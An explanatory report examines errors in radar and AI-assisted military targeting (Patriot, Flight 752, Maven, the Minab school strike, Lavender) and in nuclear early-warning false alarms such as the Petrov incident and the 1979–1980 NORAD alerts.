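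Four airliners left the same airport between 05:00 and 05:39 on similar paths. If the radar was on, all four should have appeared to come from the wrong direction, and the operator or his commanders should have noticed. Iran said the unit was on standby until 06:07, which usually means its radar was off. The Canadian team doubted that a unit on the highest alert would have stayed on standby that long, and concluded that the radar was probably on much earlier. The timing affects who was at fault, because the command structure had repeated chances to find the error only if the radar was on during those flights.

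Canada also blames Iran for leaving Tehran's airspace open and sending airlines no warning, even though Iran had lost an airliner of its own in 1988, when an American warship shot down Iran Air flight 655. Both governments had a stake in the findings. Iran was investigating its own military, while Canada had lost 55 citizens and planned to seek reparations. Canada also relied partly on classified information that outsiders cannot check. The alignment error is likely, but its cause and duration remain in dispute.

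### What each crew could have seen

The crews had very different chances of noticing these errors on their screens:

| Case | What the system presented | What could have revealed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Dhahran | No usable track of the Scud | The hours since the last restart, if the crew had known the 20-hour limit |
| Tornado | The symbol for an anti-radiation missile | A change in the jet's flight path, or a wider picture of the airspace |
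| Flight 752 | An unidentified object coming from the south-west | Its climb and speed, or the known positions of departing airliners |

At Dhahran, the range gate excluded the Scud's echoes from tracking, so the crew had no wrong label to question, and watching the display more closely would not have helped. The useful number was the battery's running time, but the Army's message did not specify how many hours should concern crews.

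The Patriot display showed the Tornado with the wrong symbol. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot displays show the computer's conclusions as icons. A missile icon does not show how broad the criteria for that classification are, or that the aircraft's IFF may have lost power. The symbol might have been corrected if the crew had watched for another minute.

The operator who fired at flight 752 may have had information besides the aircraft's direction. Misalignment changes the direction a radar shows for an object but not the speed or height, and an airliner climbing after take-off moves differently from an incoming cruise missile. However, the Government of Canada report could not establish how precisely this Tor-M1 showed altitude, or whether it had a working means of identifying civil aircraft. Comparing the display with an earlier departure would have been a simpler test. But if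 Iran's account of the standby period is true, the radar came on only five minutes before flight 752 took off, and flight 752 was the first departing airliner it could have shown him.

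## Errors in AI-assisted targeting as it has been used

Official inquiries published at least partial accounts of the Patriot and Tor-M1 errors. Much less is public about AI-assisted targeting, because the US military rarely discloses which of its strikes involved AI. Most of the evidence comes from journalists, civilian-harm monitors and officials who spoke anonymously.

### What Maven takes in and puts out

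The best-documented system is the American Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage with AI. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the programme, which also trains recognition models, from the Smart System, the software that shows users what those models find. The Smart System puts drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

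Vision models search satellite images and live drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. When a user selects a box, the system proposes weapons and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. A language model, so far Anthropic's Claude, answers questions about the data and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. People remain responsible for checking the labels.

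A target can also enter the system from an existing list of sites, without a yellow box. The military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and much less for fixed sites it has already identified, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

The main benefit is speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that was true of the older cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts (2,000 × 0.03). Even if Maven took over all the data gathering, a team of 20 could give each target only about a third as much human analysis.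 This is a rough estimate, since Cukor was speaking loosely and many of the 2,000 probably had other jobs.

### How often Maven recognises an object

The most widely quoted accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. Manson told Tech Policy Press that she started writing about the project in about 2023, when the corps gave her an unclassified demonstration. The figures therefore describe models that are now several years old.

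They also leave out false alarms. In a hypothetical case, the software finds 60 of the 100 tanks on a road but also draws boxes round 70 rocks and lorries. It has found 60 per cent of the tanks, but more than half of its boxes are wrong. An analyst who relies on the boxes needs to know both rates.

Manson's 2026 book, *Project Maven*, contains more figures, most of them for early models. In Somalia, where the military first used the software, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). Another review, *Point, click, destroy*, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also did poorly on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. *Project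 Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which takes the book's figures from The Intercept, reports that the first generation of models scored below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions and at times below 10 per cent.

These drops resemble the failure of the Air Force recogniser when its sensor and viewing angle changed. They do not show how accurate Maven is now. CSIS writes that the Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no recognition rate. None of these sources measures how often an analyst working with Maven is right, which matters more for a strike than the accuracy of either alone.

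### Somalia before and after Maven

If early Maven models were wrong so often, their use might have led to more civilian deaths. Shabibi examined this possibility in *Maven's dawn* (November 2026) for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after.

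Airwars builds its records from official statements, news reports, photographs, social media and military documents that journalists have obtained, according to The Intercept (2020). Its death counts are minimums. Bot Mutiny gives the results, from which the deaths per strike follow by division:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
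| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher rate per strike.

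The change in the last row is also less certain than it looks. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With so few strikes, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

Other changes could explain both increases. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The military no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes.

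The surge also began before the software arrived. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* dates the increase in strikes to July 2017, five months earlier. Amnesty International counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper.

It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven at first. Kraus writes that the special operations troops who received the software found it useless and disconnected it, and began using it only gradually, with a contractor's help. Some of the strikes in the right-hand column may not have involved Maven.

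Shabibi concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this, since deaths per strike did not fall. But looser rules could have hidden any improvement from AI as easily as they could have caused the increase.

A fairer test would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon does not publish the list of strikes needed for this comparison. Even for a single strike, it is hard to establish whether AI was involved. On 2 February 2024, an American strike killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A US official had spoken publicly about using computer vision to find threats during that period, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. But a military spokesperson told Airwars that an internal investigation found no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting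 for that strike.

### A vehicle that people had missed

One strike in Syria has a more direct link to Maven. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that the strike blew off his right arm and killed two friends who were driving him home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

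If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly identified a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat the people in it as fighters. Without the detection, the commander might never have known about the vehicle. A detector that misses fewer objects gives commanders more objects to judge, so it can lead to more wrongful strikes even when its labels are correct.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times republished in September. It relies on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry.

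Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, March 2026) reported at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. A UN fact-finding mission put the total at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

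The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the American target record still classed it as a Guard facility. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the compound was built sometime from 2013 to 2016. Bloomberg found that walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

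None of this required an exceptional camera. At a ground sample distance of 0.3 metres, a pitch 30 metres long (an assumed size) would be 100 pixels long, five times the length of the truck in the earlier examples. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery the military used was seven years old. Images from about 2019 would already have shown the walls and probably the pitch, so they should have contradicted the record.

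At least one American analyst noticed the changes and logged them in 2019. The digital tool the analyst used was not connected to the main target database, and the note never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder, that database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late.

The site then went through a very fast planning process. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut the time staff spent on proposed target lists from hours in past conflicts to several minutes. The New Indian Express reported that planners assessed and approved more than 1,000 potential targets within days. If, hypothetically, ten teams had worked round the clock for three days, each target would have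 received about 43 minutes.

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target before a strike, and the reviewers remained confident throughout that this one was military. They were all relying on one mistaken classification, much like the officials who reviewed the Belgrade target in 1999. An optional check of the underlying intelligence was available, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, which cut Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site.

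At Minab, the record was wrong about what the school building was used for. It had the building's location right, and the missiles hit the building. No public evidence shows a pixel-level recognition error, and no account claims that software mistook an image of the school for a naval building or drew a box in the wrong place.

Unlike a perception error, an outdated record can't be corrected by averaging more frames, and a sharper camera helps only if someone compares the new picture with the old entry. Older records are also more likely to be wrong. If one site in 1,000 became civilian each year (an invented rate), about 1 per cent of ten-year-old records would be wrong. The Decoder reports that some American target data in Syria were 10 or 20 years old.

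### Who or what officials blamed

In March, officials and former officials mostly blamed people. The New York Times reported that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and called it "human error in wartime", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, thought the analysts who compile target lists had overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database.

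The same Arms Control Association article describes a preliminary assessment by Central Command. According to that assessment, the old maps did not show that the building had become a school, and the building ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

In September, Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials involved in the inquiry. The officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to expect more of a tool than its contract promises.

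Both accounts can be true, since the March version explains how the wrong classification got into the system and the September version helps explain why nobody removed it. If staff wrongly believed that Maven was checking the age of the data, adding Maven may have weakened the human check without replacing it.

Bloomberg also reports that the site was one of the recommended targets for the first day. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that software picked out a school by itself. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry.

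The evidence on both sides is weak because it rests largely on unnamed people whose colleagues or employers might share the blame. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In May the head of Central Command promised Congress transparency, but the Pentagon's report was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes.

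### Could better software have caught the error?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel and would probably have detected the new walls and entrance. An internet search could also have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Human reviewers commonly ask for such an image comparison when they notice something odd, but a reviewer who trusted the record had no reason to ask, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

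That is an argument for running the comparison automatically on every target. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to check targets against public services such as Google Maps and refer any conflict to a person. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many, or how often the functions raised false alarms.

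False alarms would be a problem, because most sites change over a decade but few become schools. In a hypothetical case where the comparison flagged 200 of 1,000 targets and a person needed 15 minutes to resolve each flag, the checks would take 50 hours of work. Several analysts could finish in a day if commanders allowed them the time. Public listings can also be wrong, and an opponent could register a barracks as a school, so a match should prompt a closer look rather than automatically remove the target.

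The case for better software is still strong at Minab, because the evidence was plentiful and easy to see. But the simplest fix might not have needed AI. A link between the analyst's tool and the target database could have shown the 2019 note to the people preparing the strike.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also warned Albergotti of the risk of relying too much on machine outputs and cutting short human review.

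### A small error rate over many targets

Faster targeting produces more mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. At an error rate of 1 per cent, 100 targets include one wrong target on average, and 1,000 include ten. A military that hits ten times as many targets must cut its error rate to a tenth to keep the number of mistakes constant. Even at one error in 1,000, the chance of at least one wrong target among 1,000 is 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) if the errors are independent.

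The 1 per cent is an illustration, since nobody has published the true rate for the strikes on Iran. It cannot be estimated from Minab, because other wrong targets may have gone unnoticed. Errors from old records tend to cluster. If analysts neglected one region's files for years, many of the wrong entries will be there, and a spot check elsewhere would miss them.

Supporters of AI targeting expect it to lower the error rate. Kraus describes a member of the Maven team who blamed Google's resistance to the project for a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that did not involve Maven and killed ten civilians. The team member believed AI on the drone's video feed would have saved them. That is possible, but nobody can test it now. A lower error rate also saves lives overall only if the number of strikes doesn't grow faster than the rate falls. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which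 he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, but he accepts that automation could also produce deadly errors at scale.

A high volume of targets also leaves less time to review each one. With Maven's help, the 18th Airborne Corps shared as many as 267 possible targets in a day while supporting Ukraine in 2022. One officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession.

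### Lavender

The most specific claims about error rates and review times concern Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly scored people in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported them in April 2024 in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correctly linked to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The army then allowed wide use of the system's lists, which at one point included as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

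If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 in about 206 hours. These figures are not a count of deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

The reliability of the 10 per cent figure depends more on how the checkers decided that someone belonged to an armed group than on the size of the sample. If the army checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the true error rate for similar names would probably lie between about 7 and 13 per cent. But according to the officers, Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. A check that relied on the same phone records as Lavender could repeat those mistakes.

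The Israeli military rejected the description. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is a militant, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders have not been able to check either account against the system's records.

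## False alarms in nuclear early warning

The United States has released far more about its nuclear false alarms than about its AI-assisted strikes. Declassified memos and timelines show, sometimes minute by minute, what the screens displayed in 1979 and 1980 and how officers responded. The Soviet record is much thinner, even for the alarm of September 1983, which many regard as one of the times the world came closest to accidental nuclear war. Some of these alarms began with a sensor, while in others the satellites and radars worked properly and the false warning came from a computer.

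### How a satellite detects a launch

A rocket's exhaust plume gives off strong infrared light, with peaks at wavelengths near 2.7 and 4.5 micrometres. Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, calculated that a plume is bright enough to detect without a highly sensitive instrument. Distinguishing the plume from sunlight reflected by clouds and the ground is harder.

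A filter on the satellite's sensor removes most of the sunlight reflected by low clouds. The MIT researcher Geoffrey Forden explains in *SBIRS* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008) that the sensor records only a narrow band of wavelengths that water absorbs. Sunlight reflected by a low cloud passes through the air's water vapour twice, on the way down and on the way back up, so little of it reaches the satellite. A rocket soon climbs above most of the vapour, so more of its light gets through.

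The filter works less well on high clouds because there is less vapour above them to absorb sunlight. As an invented example, suppose the vapour above a low cloud lets through 10 per cent of the light in this band each way, and the vapour above a high cloud lets through 90 per cent. Then at most 1 per cent of the sunlight in this band can return from the low cloud, but up to 81 per cent can return from the high one.

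An early-warning system needs a threshold for reporting a detection. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe how American satellites compared each infrared source with recordings of earlier Soviet launches. The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also reported many harmless sources. In 1979, American command posts held 78 conference calls about detections that might have been attacks on North America, or one every four or five days. They held another 1,544 about harmless events and changes to the sensors.

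Repeated scans provide a further check because they trace the source's path, and few natural sources move like a rocket. Forden guessed that newer American satellites took an image at least once a second. But if a storm front crosses the edge of the Earth as seen from the satellite, the sun may light one thundercloud after another, making a bright spot seem to move. A second satellite in a very different position is a better safeguard, because a cloud that reflects the sun strongly towards one satellite is unlikely to do so towards the other.

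### Why the Soviet satellites viewed America from the side

American warning satellites looked down on the Earth, while the Soviet Oko ("eye") satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a rising missile would appear against cold, dark space.

This worked only if the satellite was low in the sky as seen from the missile. Podvig gives the limit as

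cos α = (R + cloud height) ÷ (R + burnout height)

R is the Earth's radius, 6,378 kilometres, and the burnout height is the missile's height when its motor stops. With clouds at 10 kilometres and burnout at 200 kilometres, α is about 14 degrees. If the satellite were more than 14 degrees above the horizontal as viewed from the missile, the background behind the missile would be cloud or ground. Podvig puts the practical limit at 12 to 15 degrees.

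Each satellite followed an elongated orbit and had the right view for only part of the day, so the design called for nine satellites spaced 160 minutes apart to cover all 24 hours. Western analysts usually attributed this arrangement to poor Soviet detectors, which could not pick out a plume against the ground. Podvig thinks inexperience mattered at least as much. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, could have had the same grazing view, but the Soviet Union did not launch its first one until 1974, when the Oko programme was already under way.

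The shallow angle also makes reflected light travel through more vapour, which blocks almost all the sunlight from low clouds but much less of the sunlight from high ones. If the path out is five times as long as in the earlier example, the vapour over the low cloud lets through only 0.001 per cent of the light (0.1⁵), while the vapour over the high cloud lets through 59 per cent (0.9⁵).

### Sunlight on 26 September 1983

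Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the Oko system reported a missile launch from the United States. The usual explanation is a reconstruction by Forden, Podvig and Postol in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). They calculated that Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have been directly between the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, and the sun at that moment. Any scattered high clouds above the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor.

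Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one point. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds reflected much more light towards the satellite, as mirrors would. As one cloud after another began to reflect the sun, the computer reported more launches, eventually five. Repeated scans did little to prevent false alarms, because a cloud that reflects the sun in one scan will probably still do so in the next.

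Forden and colleagues call this account a "guess", and it depends on their assumption that clouds were present. Two pieces of evidence support it. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. In 2006, an American warning satellite recorded unusually bright clouds near the Earth's edge when the sun, the clouds and the satellite were almost in line, although that picture combined several minutes of images, which exaggerated the brightness.

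Forden and colleagues also note that in 1984 the Soviet Union began using a geostationary satellite to view the missile fields from a second angle. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Podvig's 1994 article traces the geostationary programme to a 1973 decision, ten years before the 1983 alarm.

### What Petrov saw and reported

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer that night at Serpukhov-15, the centre south of Moscow that operated the satellites. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the fullest analysis of what he did and what could have followed. Its account of the night relies on the journalist David Hoffman's interview with Petrov.

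The computer first reported one launch. A few minutes later it reported several, which it classed as a missile attack. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. Operators also looked directly at the picture from the satellite's sensors and saw no launch. Petrov then told the command post above him that he judged the alarm false. He thought a surprise attack unlikely despite the tension of that autumn, expected a real one to involve far more than a handful of missiles, and knew that the new system was still unreliable.

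Podvig writes that the computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff, the top military command. Petrov added his judgement that it was false. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, repeats a popular version of the story in which Petrov refused to pass the alarm to Moscow.

Petrov's accounts varied. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a polemical Russian article, notes that he sometimes said he had been forbidden to use what the monitor operators saw, and sometimes that it had helped him decide. The article also quotes a retired general, Vasily Lata, who says the satellites were still undergoing trials and not yet connected to the system for ordering a launch. But Podvig says they were formally accepted into service in December 1982.

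### What the alarm could have led to

Podvig's main argument is that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch its missiles on the strength of an alarm. He describes a procedure with several steps:

1. The alarm went from Serpukhov-15 to the early-warning army, then to the Air Defence Forces and then to the General Staff. Some alarms travelled up this chain automatically, and the lower centres sent their assessments afterwards.
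2. If the General Staff considered the alarm valid, its duty officer set up a conference call with the political and military leaders, almost certainly including the General Secretary.
3. If the leaders agreed, they issued a preliminary command. In peacetime the system was physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command made it able to.
4. The General Staff then waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
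5. Only after that would the leaders issue a launch order, and they could still decide against it.

This procedure suited Soviet circumstances. The country had no warning radars close to the United States, so its leaders would have had very little time to decide before the first warheads landed, and satellites added little to it. In the 1970s American missiles were also too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos. Soviet planners therefore expected to lose much of their force and retaliate with the rest. According to one document, they thought only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

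In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch during an attack, but its procedure still required detecting explosions first.

Podvig finds no evidence that anyone above Petrov was ready to treat the alarm as real or that the General Staff considered acting on it. False alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and officers knew that the system was unreliable. He thinks they would probably have recognised this alarm as false without Petrov. If they had not, the worst likely result was a preliminary command, so he concludes that the danger "is somewhat exaggerated".

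A mistaken preliminary command would still have been dangerous, because it would have removed a physical barrier to launch and authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions. These included confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's command post. A false alarm alone could not have met those conditions.

### The case that it was a close call

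Many writers consider the incident more dangerous. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says the two countries "narrowly avoided fighting a nuclear war", and NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* credits Petrov with possibly preventing one. Forden and colleagues call the incident "all but disastrous". Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, argued that Soviet leaders, if told of an attack and given only a couple of minutes, would have decided to retaliate.

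Soviet fear of an American attack gives this view some weight. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said the agency's main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. By September 1983 he was leading the country. Senior figures in the Politburo, the military and the intelligence services feared, to varying degrees, that NATO would use its exercises that autumn as cover for a first strike.

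The procedure also did not make an early launch impossible. Podvig wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union gained the ability to launch on warning in 1982, when it connected the satellites to its nuclear command system. In 2025 he accepted that the system technically allowed this but said it would have been extremely risky. The disagreement therefore depends on whether frightened leaders would have followed a procedure that let them wait.

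Podvig has the better evidence, because he draws on interviews, memoirs and documents about how the command system worked, while the evidence of fear does not show that anyone planned to launch before a warhead landed. A report of five missiles also gave the leaders little reason to hurry. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that a warning of hundreds of missiles might have led to a mistaken launch.

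Petrov's report could still have mattered under Podvig's account. In a 2022 post for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig praises Petrov's courage and writes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the attack. The procedure may also have changed. Russia's published 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use if Russia receives reliable data on a missile launch against it or its allies, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other "air and space attack means". Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep opponents uncertain, but says a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

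### An echo from the moon, 1960

In October 1960, a new American warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) states that officers quickly understood the report was false, but does not include how many missiles were displayed, how long the alarm lasted or how officers recognized the error.

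The echoes were real, so the error lay in their interpretation. One way a radar can make such a mistake is by matching an echo to the wrong pulse. A radar calculates distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo, but an echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and by then the radar may have sent many more pulses. Suppose its software assumes that every echo comes from within 5,000 kilometres (an invented figure). The moon is about 384,400 kilometres away, and

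384,400 = 76 × 5,000 + 4,400

The software would match the echo to a pulse sent 76 pulses after the one that produced it and place the moon 4,400 kilometres away, a plausible distance for an approaching missile.

### Test data on live screens, 1979

By 1979 the United States had a formal way to assess alarms. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of conference between its four main command posts. These posts were NORAD (the US–Canadian command that analysed the warning data), Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. Duty officers held a Missile Display Conference to discuss unclear data. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people and started steps to protect the forces. A Missile Attack Conference would have included the President, but nobody had convened one by October 1980.

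Real objects triggered two of the four Threat Assessment Conferences of 1979 and 1980. In October 1979, a radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a launch. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in training, and the warning system's projection for one of them looked threatening. The other two conferences followed false data from computers when no object had triggered a sensor.

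On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack, involving 1,400 missiles according to National Security Archive documents. The Archive's 2012 account says NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. This corrects early reports that blamed an operator for loading a training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the fault.

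Within a few minutes of the alert, at least ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the President would command a nuclear war, though the President was not aboard. Crews of land-based missiles received a preliminary warning, according to Forden. Officers then checked the data coming directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack.

Sources differ on how long it took to recognize the alarm as false. The test data ran for three minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that eight minutes passed before NORAD was confident there was no attack. According to a declassified account published by the National Security Archive, the conference judged the threat false in under six minutes. The two figures may describe separate decisions by NORAD and the conference.

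NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused for lack of money. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

Soviet radar crews made similar mistakes. On 13 January 1978, without telling his superiors, a commander in the Far East ran his radar station's main computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the station worked. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a Soviet system also processed an American missile's path, which had been stored for calibration, as a real one. Podvig notes that neither alarm led the General Staff to start the launch procedure.

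### A chip that turned zeros into twos, 1980

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a faulty chip in the communications equipment replaced some of the zeros with twos, so a message that should have shown 000 missiles could show 002 or 200.

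On 28 May Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup command centre's screen briefly showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert. The next alarm, in the early hours of 3 June, lasted much longer. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) pieces together the sequence from declassified documents that disagree on some details:

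| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | Strategic Air Command sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
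| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally states that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and Strategic Air Command ends its alert a minute later |

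Soon after the first conference began, one screen showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from U.S. Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. The President's command aircraft taxied into position but did not take off.

Officers had reason to doubt the numbers because the satellites and radars showed no missiles, the numbers fit no plausible pattern of attack, and the command posts were seeing different figures. NORAD's own screen received its information by another route and never displayed the false data, and NORAD had no screen showing what it was sending to everyone else.

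The Pentagon raised the level of the conference nine minutes after NORAD had called the data false, which is harder to explain. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project calls this explanation "way too generous", since the higher conference caused an aircraft to take off.

NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the error returned. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and the backup centre's showed 2,020. Crews again started their engines. NORAD rejected the data within minutes, and the duty officers did not call a Threat Assessment Conference, but Strategic Air Command did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false reading.

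The chip is the likely cause, but random twos do not account for the 6 missiles on 6 June or the 9,000 on 28 May. Brown also told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again. NORAD removed the missile count from the test message, added a screen to show what it was transmitting, and added an error check. In a simplified version of such a check, the sender adds up the digits and sends the total with the message. If 000 arrives as 200, the digits add up to 2 but the total sent was 0, so the receiver can reject the message.

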